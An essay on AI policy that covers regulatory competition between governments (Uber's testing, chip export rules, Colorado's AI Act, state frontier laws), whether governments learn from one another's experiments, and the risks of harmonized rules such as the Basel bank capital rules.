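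The case also falls short of a race, because neither state eased its rules to win or keep Uber. Arizona's executive order was already sixteen months old when the cars arrived, so it was not a response to this dispute, though it may have been meant to attract developers in general. California kept its permit requirement. The California DMV (2017) also proposed a new permit for cars without a driver, with conditions that the NTSB describes as stricter than those for testing with an operator on board. Uber eventually returned to California, and San Francisco was one of its five test locations at the time of the crash.

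After the crash, Arizona suspended Uber's testing but was still letting other companies test in the same way when the NTSB reported in late 2019. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, first published guidance for such tests about four months after the crash. Members of the task force that wrote it told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced them. Under that guidance, a company that wants to test above 25 miles per hour needs either a second operator in the front or extra training for a single operator. Uber had tested at up to 45 miles per hour in Tempe.

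### Renting chips that the United States would not sell

Chinese AI developers got around American export controls without moving their companies. The controls stopped them from buying the most advanced AI chips, so they rented time on the same chips in data centres in other countries.

The gap came from the wording of an American rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule didn't expressly specify whether a chip that stayed in Malaysia but did calculations for a Chinese customer was "for" that customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the top ten importers of AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said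 it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader framework for chip exports from the last days of the Biden administration, which added to the doubt about what was allowed.

Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that these purchases needed a licence too. One anonymous industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad while the licence requirement was unclear, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia’s top chips reach Chinese*. An estimate from a single source gives at best a rough idea of the scale.

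The United States closed the rental gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

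BIS also anticipated some obvious ways around the new rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A customer can't stay under the limit by spreading its work across linked data centres, because their capacity counts together. Renting through an intermediary doesn't help either. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts serving a restricted customer on that scale.

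Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, though many US-headquartered buyers are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

In this case, arbitrage was followed by a tighter rule, whereas the race argument predicts a looser one. But the gap stayed open for about three years. Few other governments could have closed it the way the United States could, because the chips depend on American technology and US rules can therefore apply to them abroad. A country that regulates AI models without controlling anything their developers need would have a harder time closing such a gap.

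The renting may have been illegal. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already covered it, though an article in the National Law Review treats that claim with open disbelief. If BIS is right, some of this was an unpunished breach of existing rules, and the remedy was enforcement as much as a new law.

The arbitrage created the problem, but other events also help explain why the United States acted when it did. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and a scandal may have determined the timing of the rule. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to VOA. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how that controversy drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to supply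 restricted chips to China.

American chip policy had also moved in the other direction earlier that year. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption against licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and introduced case-by-case review. Lau and colleagues report that the administration had agreed to such sales after months of lobbying by Huang. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Lobbying explains this change better than competition between governments to have the weakest rule.

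It's also hard to say how any of this affected AI safety. Export controls limit who can train powerful models but don't regulate how carefully they do it. The case is useful mainly because it shows how quickly computing work can move to another country when the rules allow it, and that a government with enough leverage can act to restrict that work even after it moves.

### Colorado's replaced AI Act

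Colorado is the closest example of an American state easing an AI rule to stay competitive. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed an act that Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) called the most far-reaching AI regulations in the nation. The act targeted discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. It would have required developers to disclose foreseeable risks of discrimination and report them to the state's attorney general.

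Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators delayed it in August 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. The new law covers automated decision tools that materially influence important decisions. It requires documenting the tools and telling consumers about them, and it gives consumers some rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators dropped the earlier requirement for bias audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools and doesn't let individuals sue.

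In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) point to complaints from industry and the federal government to explain the state's reversal. Both did complain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged Governor Polis to veto the original bill. After he signed it, a group of trade associations told him in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that it would harm Colorado's businesses, AI startups and future economic growth.

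Federal pressure came later. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado, arguing that the act unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the act. Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

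Colorado began to revise the act before the lawsuit, although those dates alone make it look as if the lawsuit killed it. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the original, long before Trump's order. The replacement followed recommendations from a working group that he had convened the previous autumn, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. LexBlog reports that the state's attorney general agreed to the judge's order because a rewrite was already on the way. The lawsuit may have made legislators act faster, and it may help to explain why they also removed a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged.

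Competition with other states is also part of the explanation. When Polis signed the act in 2024, he wrote that he worried a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Two years later, his office said the replacement would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026).

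That still isn't enough to establish a race. The trade associations warned about the state's economy in general, which is weaker evidence than a credible threat by a developer to move elsewhere. Polis also supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Someone who mainly wanted to undercut other states would have little reason to want Congress to take away every state's power to do so, and he seems to have disliked state AI regulation in itself.

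Another plausible explanation is that lawmakers sincerely thought the original act needed revision. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who championed it, also sponsored the replacement, which had bipartisan support. He may have come to think the replacement was a better law, or he may have settled for what he could get.

Coloradans lost protections that the original act promised but that never took effect. If the bias audits would have worked, some people will suffer discrimination that the act would have prevented. Nobody can estimate how many, because no company ever had to carry out an audit under it. The act also had little to do with the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so its fate is weak evidence about what would happen to a law that addressed them.

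### States that added rules

While Colorado was retreating from its AI law, other states passed laws aimed at frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Illinois then passed SB 315, which added independent audits. If the states were racing to the bottom, we would expect the later laws to be easier on developers than California's.

California also had more to lose than any other state, because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Its legislators may have felt safe because a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still want to sell in California, and would still have to follow a rule that applies to everyone who sells there.

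However, these laws may require too little to drive developers away. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding frontier AI bill that much of the industry opposed. Three states have shown that they can add modest duties without an exodus of developers, but they haven't tested what developers would do if a state could hold back a new model for six months.

Few states have gone even that far. The Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation, counted 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. Only 33 of them, or 12%, regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. Most of the others do things like fund research, set up task forces or clarify that laws against child pornography also cover AI-generated images.

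The number of bills is even more misleading. White House adviser David Sacks cited about 1,200 state AI bills in 2026 as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions". Only 26 of the laws states passed in 2025 regulated private development or use of AI.

Competition between governments has had little to weaken so far because few binding AI rules exist. It might instead stop legislators from passing laws, for fear of driving business away. We can't tell how often this happens by counting laws, since a state might have no AI law because its legislators are afraid, indifferent or slow.

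However, states as a group have been adding rules for private companies, which doesn't look like a race to weaken them. If the figures of 26 and 33 rest on the same definition, states passed seven binding laws in 2023 and 2024 combined, and 26 in 2025. Some of the 33 are narrow, and legislators can repeal them, as Colorado's did.

### Rivalry between nations

A national government may weaken its AI rules because it fears that a rival country will build more powerful AI first and thinks safety rules would slow its own developers down. It would do so even if developers could not move to another country.

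Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this fear now dominates AI policy. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says that governments and companies have used it since 2022 to justify dismantling rules. His main examples are American. President Trump described AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership, and Vice President Vance warned at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI and Google both invoked global competition when they advised the government on its AI plans.

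Abiri mainly argues that the sacrifice doesn't make a country more secure, and he disputes three assumptions behind it. The first is that a faster country will keep its lead. He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation. In response, he cites companies that say good governance helped them and research that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer. He thinks it makes a country less safe, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later by spreading the means to make biological weapons, and eventually by leading to systems that nobody can control.

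The first argument is weaker than it looks. A small gap may make a government more anxious to hurry, because it could fall behind within months, and even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the leading country used its AI systems to build better ones. The second argument relies on environmental rules, which are an imperfect guide because they mostly add expense, while a rule for frontier models may add delay. His warning about shared danger holds up better, since a country's own AI can harm its people whether or not the country wins the race.

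Abiri's title is also in tension with his argument. In the two-country game described earlier, each country gains by relaxing its rules whatever the other does, so both need an agreement to stop. But if deregulation brings no advantage, as Abiri argues, each country does better by keeping its rules even if its rival drops them. Governments would then be racing because of a mistaken belief, and each could stop on its own without a treaty. If he is wrong and cutting safety rules does give a country a useful lead, persuasion won't be enough to end the race.

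Most of Abiri's evidence on whether rivalry causes deregulation is what officials and companies say. Companies that want fewer rules have an obvious reason to talk about China. Abiri acknowledges this, writing that the idea survives because it serves powerful interests. That makes it harder to tell whether governments are acting out of fear of a rival or giving companies what they wanted anyway.

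Fear of China doesn't explain some American decisions well. The federal government fought Colorado over a discrimination law that would have done little to slow the country's most advanced models. Commonplace reports that objections to "woke" state laws are among the administration's chief reasons for wanting a federal standard. The White House also opposed a bill in Republican-led Utah, so dislike of Democratic states can't be the only reason. The H200 decision is even harder to attribute to rivalry, because an administration that cared only about staying ahead of China would not have agreed to sell China better chips.

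Rivalry can also produce stricter rules. The United States tightened its controls on rented chips to keep computing power from Chinese developers. The Senate also rejected the ten-year moratorium by 99 votes to 1, even though supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Senators had other reasons for that vote, but the warning wasn't enough to pass the moratorium.

Abiri also cites a more traditional threat to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and the EU adopted the act the following year with duties for general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed some of the act's other duties, but Altman's withdrawn threat doesn't explain the delay well.

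Of all these cases, American federal policy is the closest to a race, since senior officials openly cite a foreign rival as their reason for wanting fewer rules. But Congress had never passed a frontier safety law for them to weaken, and the administration has mostly worked to remove rules made by others.

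## Do governments learn from one another's experiments?

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in his dissent that a state could "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) notes that Supreme Court justices have since used his argument to defend letting states decide on matters from assisted suicide to medical marijuana. People who want AI rules to differ between governments now make the same argument.

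Other governments can learn from a state's experiment only under several conditions, so the process is harder than Brandeis made it sound. Some state must be willing to go first. Its rule must change what happens there but not elsewhere, or there will be nothing to compare it with. Someone has to measure the results, and a rule that works in one state has to suit others. Politicians elsewhere must then copy the rule because it worked, not because their party likes it.

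The damage from a failed experiment also has to stay inside the state. That was a safe assumption for ice, because a bad licensing law in Oklahoma would mostly have hurt people who bought ice there. A country that lets developers release frontier models without any tests is also running an experiment, but people in other countries share the risk.

### Waiting for a neighbour to try

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why governments may avoid experiments that would benefit everyone. The fictional countries of Arden and Brill, introduced earlier, could each try a new way of auditing frontier models. A country that runs a trial loses 0.3 through the inspectors, the delays and the political trouble. The trial has a 0.5 chance of success, and a successful audit system is worth 1 to any country that uses it. For now, we assume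 that both countries need exactly the same thing and can copy each other for free.

If Arden were alone in the world, it would run the trial, because the expected benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3 by 0.2.

Now suppose Brill is already running a trial. If Arden waits, it has a 0.5 chance of copying a success at no cost, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If Arden also runs a trial, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 0.75, but subtracting the trial's cost of 0.3 leaves an expected payoff of 0.45. Arden therefore does better by waiting.

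| | Arden expects | Brill expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither runs a trial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Brill runs a trial | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both run trials | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Free-riding doesn't stop all experiments, because either country gains 0.2 by running a trial when the other runs none. But only one country runs a trial, and their combined gain is 0.7 instead of the 0.9 that two trials would have given them.

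Arden's trial makes a difference only if it succeeds and Brill's fails. The chance of that is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a trial succeeds. A country will wait if a trial costs more than this. A country with more neighbours has more reason to wait, since one of them will probably find something worth copying.

A country is less likely to wait if its neighbour's policy would suit it badly. Suppose that Arden's courts and agencies differ from Brill's, so that each country would lose 0.2 from the adjustments needed to use the other's audit system. With these numbers, that loss is just enough to make both countries run trials. Together they can expect 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 they would get if they were identical and one waited. Some difference between neighbours can therefore help both.

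However, one of Callander and Harstad's two main results is that governments can also exaggerate their differences. If Arden and Brill are only slightly different, each has a reason to choose a policy that its neighbour will find hard to use, even if another policy would suit itself better, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. Arden might, for example, build its audit around a government laboratory that Brill doesn't have. Both would be better off testing policies closer to each other's needs. Few legislators probably plan this far ahead, but they often write laws that fit only their own institutions, which has the same effect on their neighbours.

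Making copies less valuable also encourages trials. If Arden got less than 80% of the benefit by copying Brill's success, it would run its own trial. Publishing everything governments learn makes the results more useful to other countries but also gives them more reason to wait. Payment works better because it encourages trials without limiting what countries share. If Arden had to pay Brill slightly more than 0.1 to copy a success, both countries would run trials. Governments don't normally charge each other for ideas, but a central government could offer a prize instead.

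Callander and Harstad's other main result is that governments may run better experiments if they expect to harmonize later. Suppose Arden and Brill know that a joint body will eventually choose one of their policies and impose it on both. A country that runs no trial risks being bound by its neighbour's policy, even if that policy failed. Each country therefore has an extra reason to run a trial, and to choose a policy that the joint body might prefer.

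Expecting a common rule encourages experimentation only under some conditions. In one example, a trial has a one-in-three chance of success and costs 0.25. If the two countries will always decide for themselves, both test their preferred policies only when using the neighbour's policy would lower their payoff by at least 0.25. If they expect a common rule, a loss of about 0.17 is enough. But with the 0.5 chance of success in the first example, the common rule adds no incentive to experiment and may force one country to give up a policy that worked. The case for harmonization is also weaker when there are many countries. Among fifty states, harmonization could improve on independence only if each trial had less than a 2% chance of success.

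The result can change if countries benefit simply from having the same rule. For instance, Arden's audit may be worth more if Brill also blocks the models that fail it. If that benefit is large enough, harmonization is better even when it doesn't encourage experiments.

### Whether a central government would experiment more

Brandeis seems to have assumed that a national government can only experiment on the whole nation at once. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) builds that assumption into a two-region model. Each region can keep a policy with a known result or try a new one, and it learns something from its neighbour's experience. Independent regions usually experiment too little, because they ignore the value of their results to each other. A central government takes that value into account, but it has to impose the same policy on both regions.

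In Strumpf's model, a central government experiments more than independent regions do if a policy that works in one region is likely to work in others, or if there are many regions. But independent regions can experiment more if they have several new policies to choose from, because a region learns more by testing a policy its neighbour isn't testing.

Cai and Treisman object that central governments treat regions differently all the time. A 2003 survey counted "well over 100" pilot schemes that the British government had run in selected districts over five years. Officials tested payments for staying in school in 15 areas and treatment sentences for minor drug offences in four towns. The survey's author worried that, with so many pilots, the government might run out of untouched places.

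In Cai and Treisman's model, a country has three districts, and a national politician needs to win only two of them. She can run a risky experiment in the district she expects to lose, whose residents bear the risk, and use the results to benefit the other two. Independent districts cannot do this, and they tend to duplicate each other's work by all testing the most promising idea. Cai and Treisman conclude that central governments usually experiment more than is good for their citizens as a whole, while independent governments experiment less.

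Cheng and Li (2019) find in *Laboratories of Democracy* that decentralized governments learn more only if their districts are sufficiently alike, which is nearly the opposite of Strumpf's conclusion that similarity favours the central government. These results are all theoretical and depend heavily on what each model assumes about voters and central governments. But in the models of Strumpf, Cai and Treisman, and Callander and Harstad, independent governments often experiment too little when they can easily copy each other.

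The comparison with a central government also has limited use for AI. It fits Congress and the American states fairly well, but there is no world government to assign one kind of audit to Arden and another to Brill. Countries can experiment separately or negotiate a joint experiment, but negotiators don't have a national government's power to choose test sites.

### What states copy

Governments copy each other, sometimes without much thought. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. To show that governments learn from each other, a researcher has to find that they copy successful policies more often than unsuccessful ones.

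Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, found that American states were more likely to copy a successful children's health insurance programme than a failing one. He studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which states insure children from poorer families. For pairs of states in each year from 1998 to 2001, he examined whether one changed its programme to resemble the other's. Evidence of success mattered especially for changes that cut costs, and for changes made by legislatures rather than administrative agencies. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets.

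The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures* describes how Volden later studied failure in the same way, looking at pairs of states with similar policies for moving people from welfare into work between 1997 and 2002. A state was more likely to drop a policy if that policy had already failed in the other state.

These are the best results for Brandeis's theory, but both come from fields where outcomes appear quickly. A state can count insured children or people in work every year. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) points out that learning can also be political, with lawmakers copying what was popular. Livermore, a legal scholar, argues in *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017) that experiments also teach politicians about campaign techniques and electoral incentives, and that nothing guarantees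 the public will benefit from what they learn.

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) collected 602 laws that states adopted between the 1950s and the 2010s, on subjects from guns to taxes, and estimated what made a state likely to adopt each one. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor was whether nearby states had already adopted the law. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether politically aligned states had adopted it, and the most important kind of alignment is having the same party in control of the state government.

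The older pattern could reflect learning, since officials probably know more about what happens next door, but it could also reflect competition between neighbours or their similar needs. The newer pattern is harder to explain as learning. DellaVigna and Kim found that party control remained just as important after they used surveys to account for differences in what voters wanted. They also found that, in the last two decades but not before, states became more likely to pass laws aligned with a party after it gained full control of a previously divided government.

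Party politics can affect which states adopt a policy even when the federal government pays for most of it. From 2014, the federal government paid US states to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to more poor adults. It covered the whole cost for newly eligible people through 2016 and at least 90% after that. Republican-leaning states adopted the expansion later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics had made no difference to how soon it joined.

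DellaVigna and Kim don't know how well most of the 602 laws worked, so they can't say how often states copied a success. In a smaller group of policies that economists had evaluated, they could roughly separate the effective from the ineffective, and party politics had become more important to the spread of both. Volden's two studies end in 2001 and 2002, about when party alignment became the strongest predictor of adoption, so they may describe learning that has since weakened.

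States also adopt new laws faster than they used to, which leaves less time to wait for results. New York and Illinois followed California's frontier AI law before anyone could know whether it had prevented any harm. Democrats control all three state governments. Three states are too few to test a theory, but they fit the newer pattern.

### What China's trials taught its government

China has run policy experiments on a larger scale than almost any other country. Its central government usually tests a policy in selected places, sometimes in several rounds, before deciding whether to apply it nationally. This should solve the free-riding problem, because the central government decides which places go first.

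Wang and Yang (*Policy Experimentation in China*, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. More than 80% of the experiments took place in areas that were better off than those left out. Politicians' incentives accounted for nearly half of this bias. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and ministers' political connections influenced their choice of places.

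Local governments then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. During a trial they spent almost 5% more on the relevant policy area, and the extra spending ended when the policy went national. A policy could therefore look better in the trial than it would in ordinary use.

The central government could have corrected for this, but Wang and Yang find that it didn't fully do so. A local government's chance windfall from land sales during a trial made the central government significantly more likely to adopt the policy nationwide, even though the windfall was no evidence of the policy's quality. After a national rollout, places that resembled the test sites benefited substantially more than others.

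A trial of AI audits could go wrong in the same way. Suppose Arden tests its audit on two developers that volunteered. They give the auditors their best engineers and full access to their models because they want the trial to go well. If Arden then requires audits from everyone, reluctant developers may provide only the minimum the law demands. Brill, which copied the rule after reading about the successful trial, would have the same problem.

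### Why state laws make poor experiments

In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen (2018) list what a useful policy experiment needs beyond different rules in different places. Someone should have a hypothesis, and the policies should differ in a way that tests it. Researchers have to control for other influences, collect data and document what they find. They should then repeat the experiment, with adjustments, before relying on the answer. Wiseman and Owen count messy efforts as experiments and don't expect governments to meet laboratory standards, but they argue that American states often fall short even of this looser definition.

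Controlling for other influences is especially hard. If Arden's audit law differs from Brill's in five ways and Arden has fewer incidents, nobody can tell which difference was responsible, or whether Arden's developers were more careful to begin with. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, but assigning laws to states at random would take away the states' freedom to choose, which is the purpose of a federal system.

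Timing also makes it harder to learn from policy experiments. Wiseman and Owen give the example of a land-use policy that succeeds during an economic boom while a similar one fails in a recession a few years later. A state may also abandon its own policy as soon as a neighbour's looks promising, before anyone has enough data to tell whether the early results were luck.

Officials often have little reason to collect data on whether a policy works. The people who introduced it already believe in it, and a careful evaluation takes money from the programme and might prove them wrong. Much of the benefit of an evaluation would also go to other states. Even if two states keep records, they may define and count things differently. In fast-moving fields, even finding out what rules other states currently have can be hard.

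Wiseman and Owen base their case on how American government works and on selected examples. They don't measure how many state laws would qualify as experiments. But their examples show that governments can run better experiments. After the dust storms of the 1930s, the federal government built research stations across the country, tested methods of protecting soil and learned how to persuade farmers to use them. The programme became a joint effort by federal, state and local governments, with hundreds of scientific papers on what worked.

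### Comparing AI rules

AI policies are harder to compare across governments than children's health insurance policies, because one government's AI rule can affect models sold elsewhere. If Arden insures more children, the number of insured children in Brill stays the same, so Brill can serve as a comparison. But a frontier developer is likely to train one model for all its markets and run one safety process for it. If Arden requires an audit, the developer audits the same model it sells in Brill.

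Suppose Arden and Brill would each have four serious incidents a year without the audit, and the audit prevents half of them in both countries. Each would record two incidents, although only Arden has an audit law. Someone comparing the two countries would conclude that the law had no effect, when it had prevented two incidents in each.

Comparing incidents before and after the law wouldn't help much, because the models change as well. If incidents rise after Arden introduces its audit, the audit may have failed, or the new models may be more capable and more widely used. Researchers could instead compare developers covered by the law with those that aren't. But there are few frontier developers, and the ones it doesn't cover will often have smaller models or different customers.

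The comparison works better for rules about how local organisations use AI. If Arden requires bias audits for hiring tools and Brill doesn't, employers in the two countries may behave differently. They make thousands of hiring decisions a year, enough for researchers to look for a pattern. Colorado's original AI Act might have provided such a test, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

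Catastrophic risks are much harder to study because serious accidents are rare. Suppose audits halve the annual chance of a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be 82% without audits and 90% with them, so there would probably be none under either policy. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to reject, at the usual 5% significance level, the possibility that the audits did nothing and the risk stayed at 2%.

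Fifty countries with separate AI industries could in principle collect those 150 years of experience in three years. But if all fifty use the same few models, one flaw could harm them all at once, and their fifty records would provide little more information than one. Shared models therefore remove the comparison group and also prevent governments from making up for the rarity of accidents by pooling their results.

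Less serious incidents are more common, but a country that requires developers to report them will learn about more of them than a country that doesn't. If Arden has a reporting law and records 40 incidents, while Brill relies on newspapers and finds 5, Arden will look eight times as dangerous, though it may be safer. A fair comparison would require a shared definition of an incident and a similar duty to report, so governments would need to harmonize their reporting rules before they could learn much from differences in their other rules.

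A single accident can still teach governments something if investigators can work out how it happened. Pennsylvania wrote its testing guidance after the Uber crash in Arizona, and it didn't need a comparison group to see that an inattentive operator was dangerous. But the lesson came after a death, and the crash didn't show how many lives the new guidance would save.

### What governments could learn soon

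Governments can find out whether a rule is workable long before they know whether it prevents disasters. A country that introduces audits can learn within a year or two whether auditors get enough access, whether two auditors reach the same conclusion about the same model, how long an audit takes, and whether developers change the model afterwards. Other countries can use these findings even if the developer follows the same process everywhere, because the findings are about the audit itself.

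A regulator can also evaluate its incident reporting rules. It can count how many reports arrive on time and how many contain enough detail to act on, assess whether it has the staff to read them, and compare them with incidents that journalists or researchers discover independently. If developers report only trivial problems, other governments can write a better definition of a reportable incident.

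| What governments want to know | What they could measure | When they might know |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers and auditors carry out the audit? | Cost, delays, access to the model | Within a year or two |
| Do auditors find dangerous flaws? | Flaws found in models where testers had planted them | Within a few years, for known kinds of flaw |
| Do incident reports reach regulators in a useful form? | Late, missing and vague reports | Within a year or two |
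| Do developers fix what auditors find? | Changes to the model before release | Within a few years |
| Does the law prevent catastrophes? | Accidents that didn't happen | Perhaps never from accident records alone |

Planting flaws, as in the table's second row, would let a government test auditors without waiting for an accident. The government could alter a model to behave dangerously under certain conditions, then ask several auditors to find the problem. Finding it wouldn't show that an auditor could also find a flaw nobody had thought of, but an auditor who misses it probably won't do better with an unfamiliar flaw.

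Governments might copy a rule because it is workable and assume that it also improves safety. For example, a two-week audit that every developer passes would look like a success on paper, but governments couldn't tell from the pass rate alone whether the models were safe or the tests were weak.

So Brill could learn from Arden how to run an audit and save years of trial and error, but it would still be almost as uncertain as before about how much the audit reduces the chance of catastrophe. To estimate that, governments have to rely on other evidence, such as laboratory tests, investigations of near misses and arguments about how a disaster might happen. They can share this evidence even if their laws are the same.

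### The case for Europe and America to keep differing

In *AI regulation tradeoffs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan (2025) thinks the United States tends to regulate too little and too late, while the European Union does too much too soon, and that the world may be better off if they continue to disagree. His case for different rules doesn't depend on a controlled comparison.

He traces the two mistakes to different causes. The United States waits until an industry is big enough to matter, and by then the industry has the money and lobbyists to weaken any rules. He gives cryptocurrency as an example. Europe acts while a new industry is still small and established companies have more influence over the debate. Banks that feel threatened by cryptocurrency, for instance, can push regulators towards excessive caution.

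In Rajan's account, developers can use the difference between American and European rules to everyone's advantage. An American company launches a chatbot with few restrictions, learns from its mistakes and grows. To sell in Europe it must meet stricter standards, but by then it can afford to find a cheap way to meet them. It may later add those safety improvements to its American product. The world gets a product that Europe's rules might have stopped at the start, in a safer version than American rules would have required.

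Rajan's argument works even if developers use one safety process everywhere. Using a single process spoils a comparison between Arden and Brill, but it would also carry a safety improvement from Europe to America. Neither government needs to study the other's results, because the companies do the learning. His argument is therefore stronger than a simple appeal to governments as laboratories, since it doesn't depend on several conditions that AI seems unlikely to meet.

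Rajan offers no data on how often this happens, and he calls it the ideal scenario. Companies can also limit the safer version to Europe or stay out of that market, as Meta and Apple did with some AI models. The sequence also takes time, so if an American developer releases a model worldwide at once, or publishes its weights, European rules cannot improve it first.

Rajan's examples of tolerable early errors are chatbots that spread falsehoods or discriminate. He recognises that such errors can be extremely harmful when a chatbot talks to millions of people, but they happen often enough for a company to notice and correct them. A model that helps someone release a pathogen could do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Rajan accepts that American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up, but his argument includes no way to prevent this.

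He is more worried that one side will force its rulebook on the other. If he is right that America regulates too late and Europe regulates too early and too heavily, this would spread one side's mistake to the whole world.

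## What happens when every country adopts the same mistaken rule?

A mistaken rule is more dangerous when every country follows it. They all fail together, and the failure can last for years because no country can correct a shared rule alone.

Suppose ten countries need a rule for auditing frontier models, and any rule they write has a 30% chance of relying on a test that misses dangerous models. If each country writes its own rule, on average three of the ten will get it wrong. If they all share one, there is a 30% chance that all ten get it wrong and a 70% chance that none does. The average is three either way, but with a shared rule, any mistake affects all ten countries at once.

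How long a mistake lasts depends on how soon governments notice it and how soon they can then amend the rule. They notice later if every country follows the same rule. If Brill uses a different test from Arden's and finds a dangerous flaw in a model that passed Arden's audit, Arden learns that its own test is inadequate. If both use the same test, the model passes both audits, and each result seems to confirm the other.

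Amending a rule takes longer when more governments have to agree. Suppose each government independently has a 90% chance of accepting a particular amendment in any given year. One government acting alone would need just over a year on average. Twelve governments that all had to accept in the same year would need about three and a half years, and 27 would need about 17. Real governments may be quicker because they bargain and put pressure on each other.

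Now suppose that a country with its own rule takes two years to notice a mistake and one more to correct it, while ten countries with a common rule take six years for each step. Separate rules would lead to an average of nine country-years of bad audits (three countries for three years), and the common rule would lead to an average of 36 (a 30% chance of ten countries for twelve years). The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how lock-in can do a lot of damage even if a common rule is no more likely to be wrong.

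### How the Basel rules favoured mortgages

Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that common rules for banks helped turn an American housing problem into the global financial crisis of 2007–2009. The rules came from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that agreed in 1988 on how much capital international banks must hold. Capital, which is mostly money from a bank's owners, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Holding it is expensive for shareholders, so banks have a reason to prefer assets that require less of it.

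The committee set a basic requirement of 8% and reduced it for assets that it considered safer. Romano gives these simplified figures:

| What a bank did with $1,000 | Capital it had to hold |
|---|---|
| Lent it to a company | $80 |
| Lent it to a home buyer | $40 |
| Bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities | $16 |
| Bought US government bonds | $0 |

A mortgage-backed security pays investors out of the repayments on a pool of home loans. With $40 of capital, a bank could make a $1,000 home loan or hold $2,500 of these securities.

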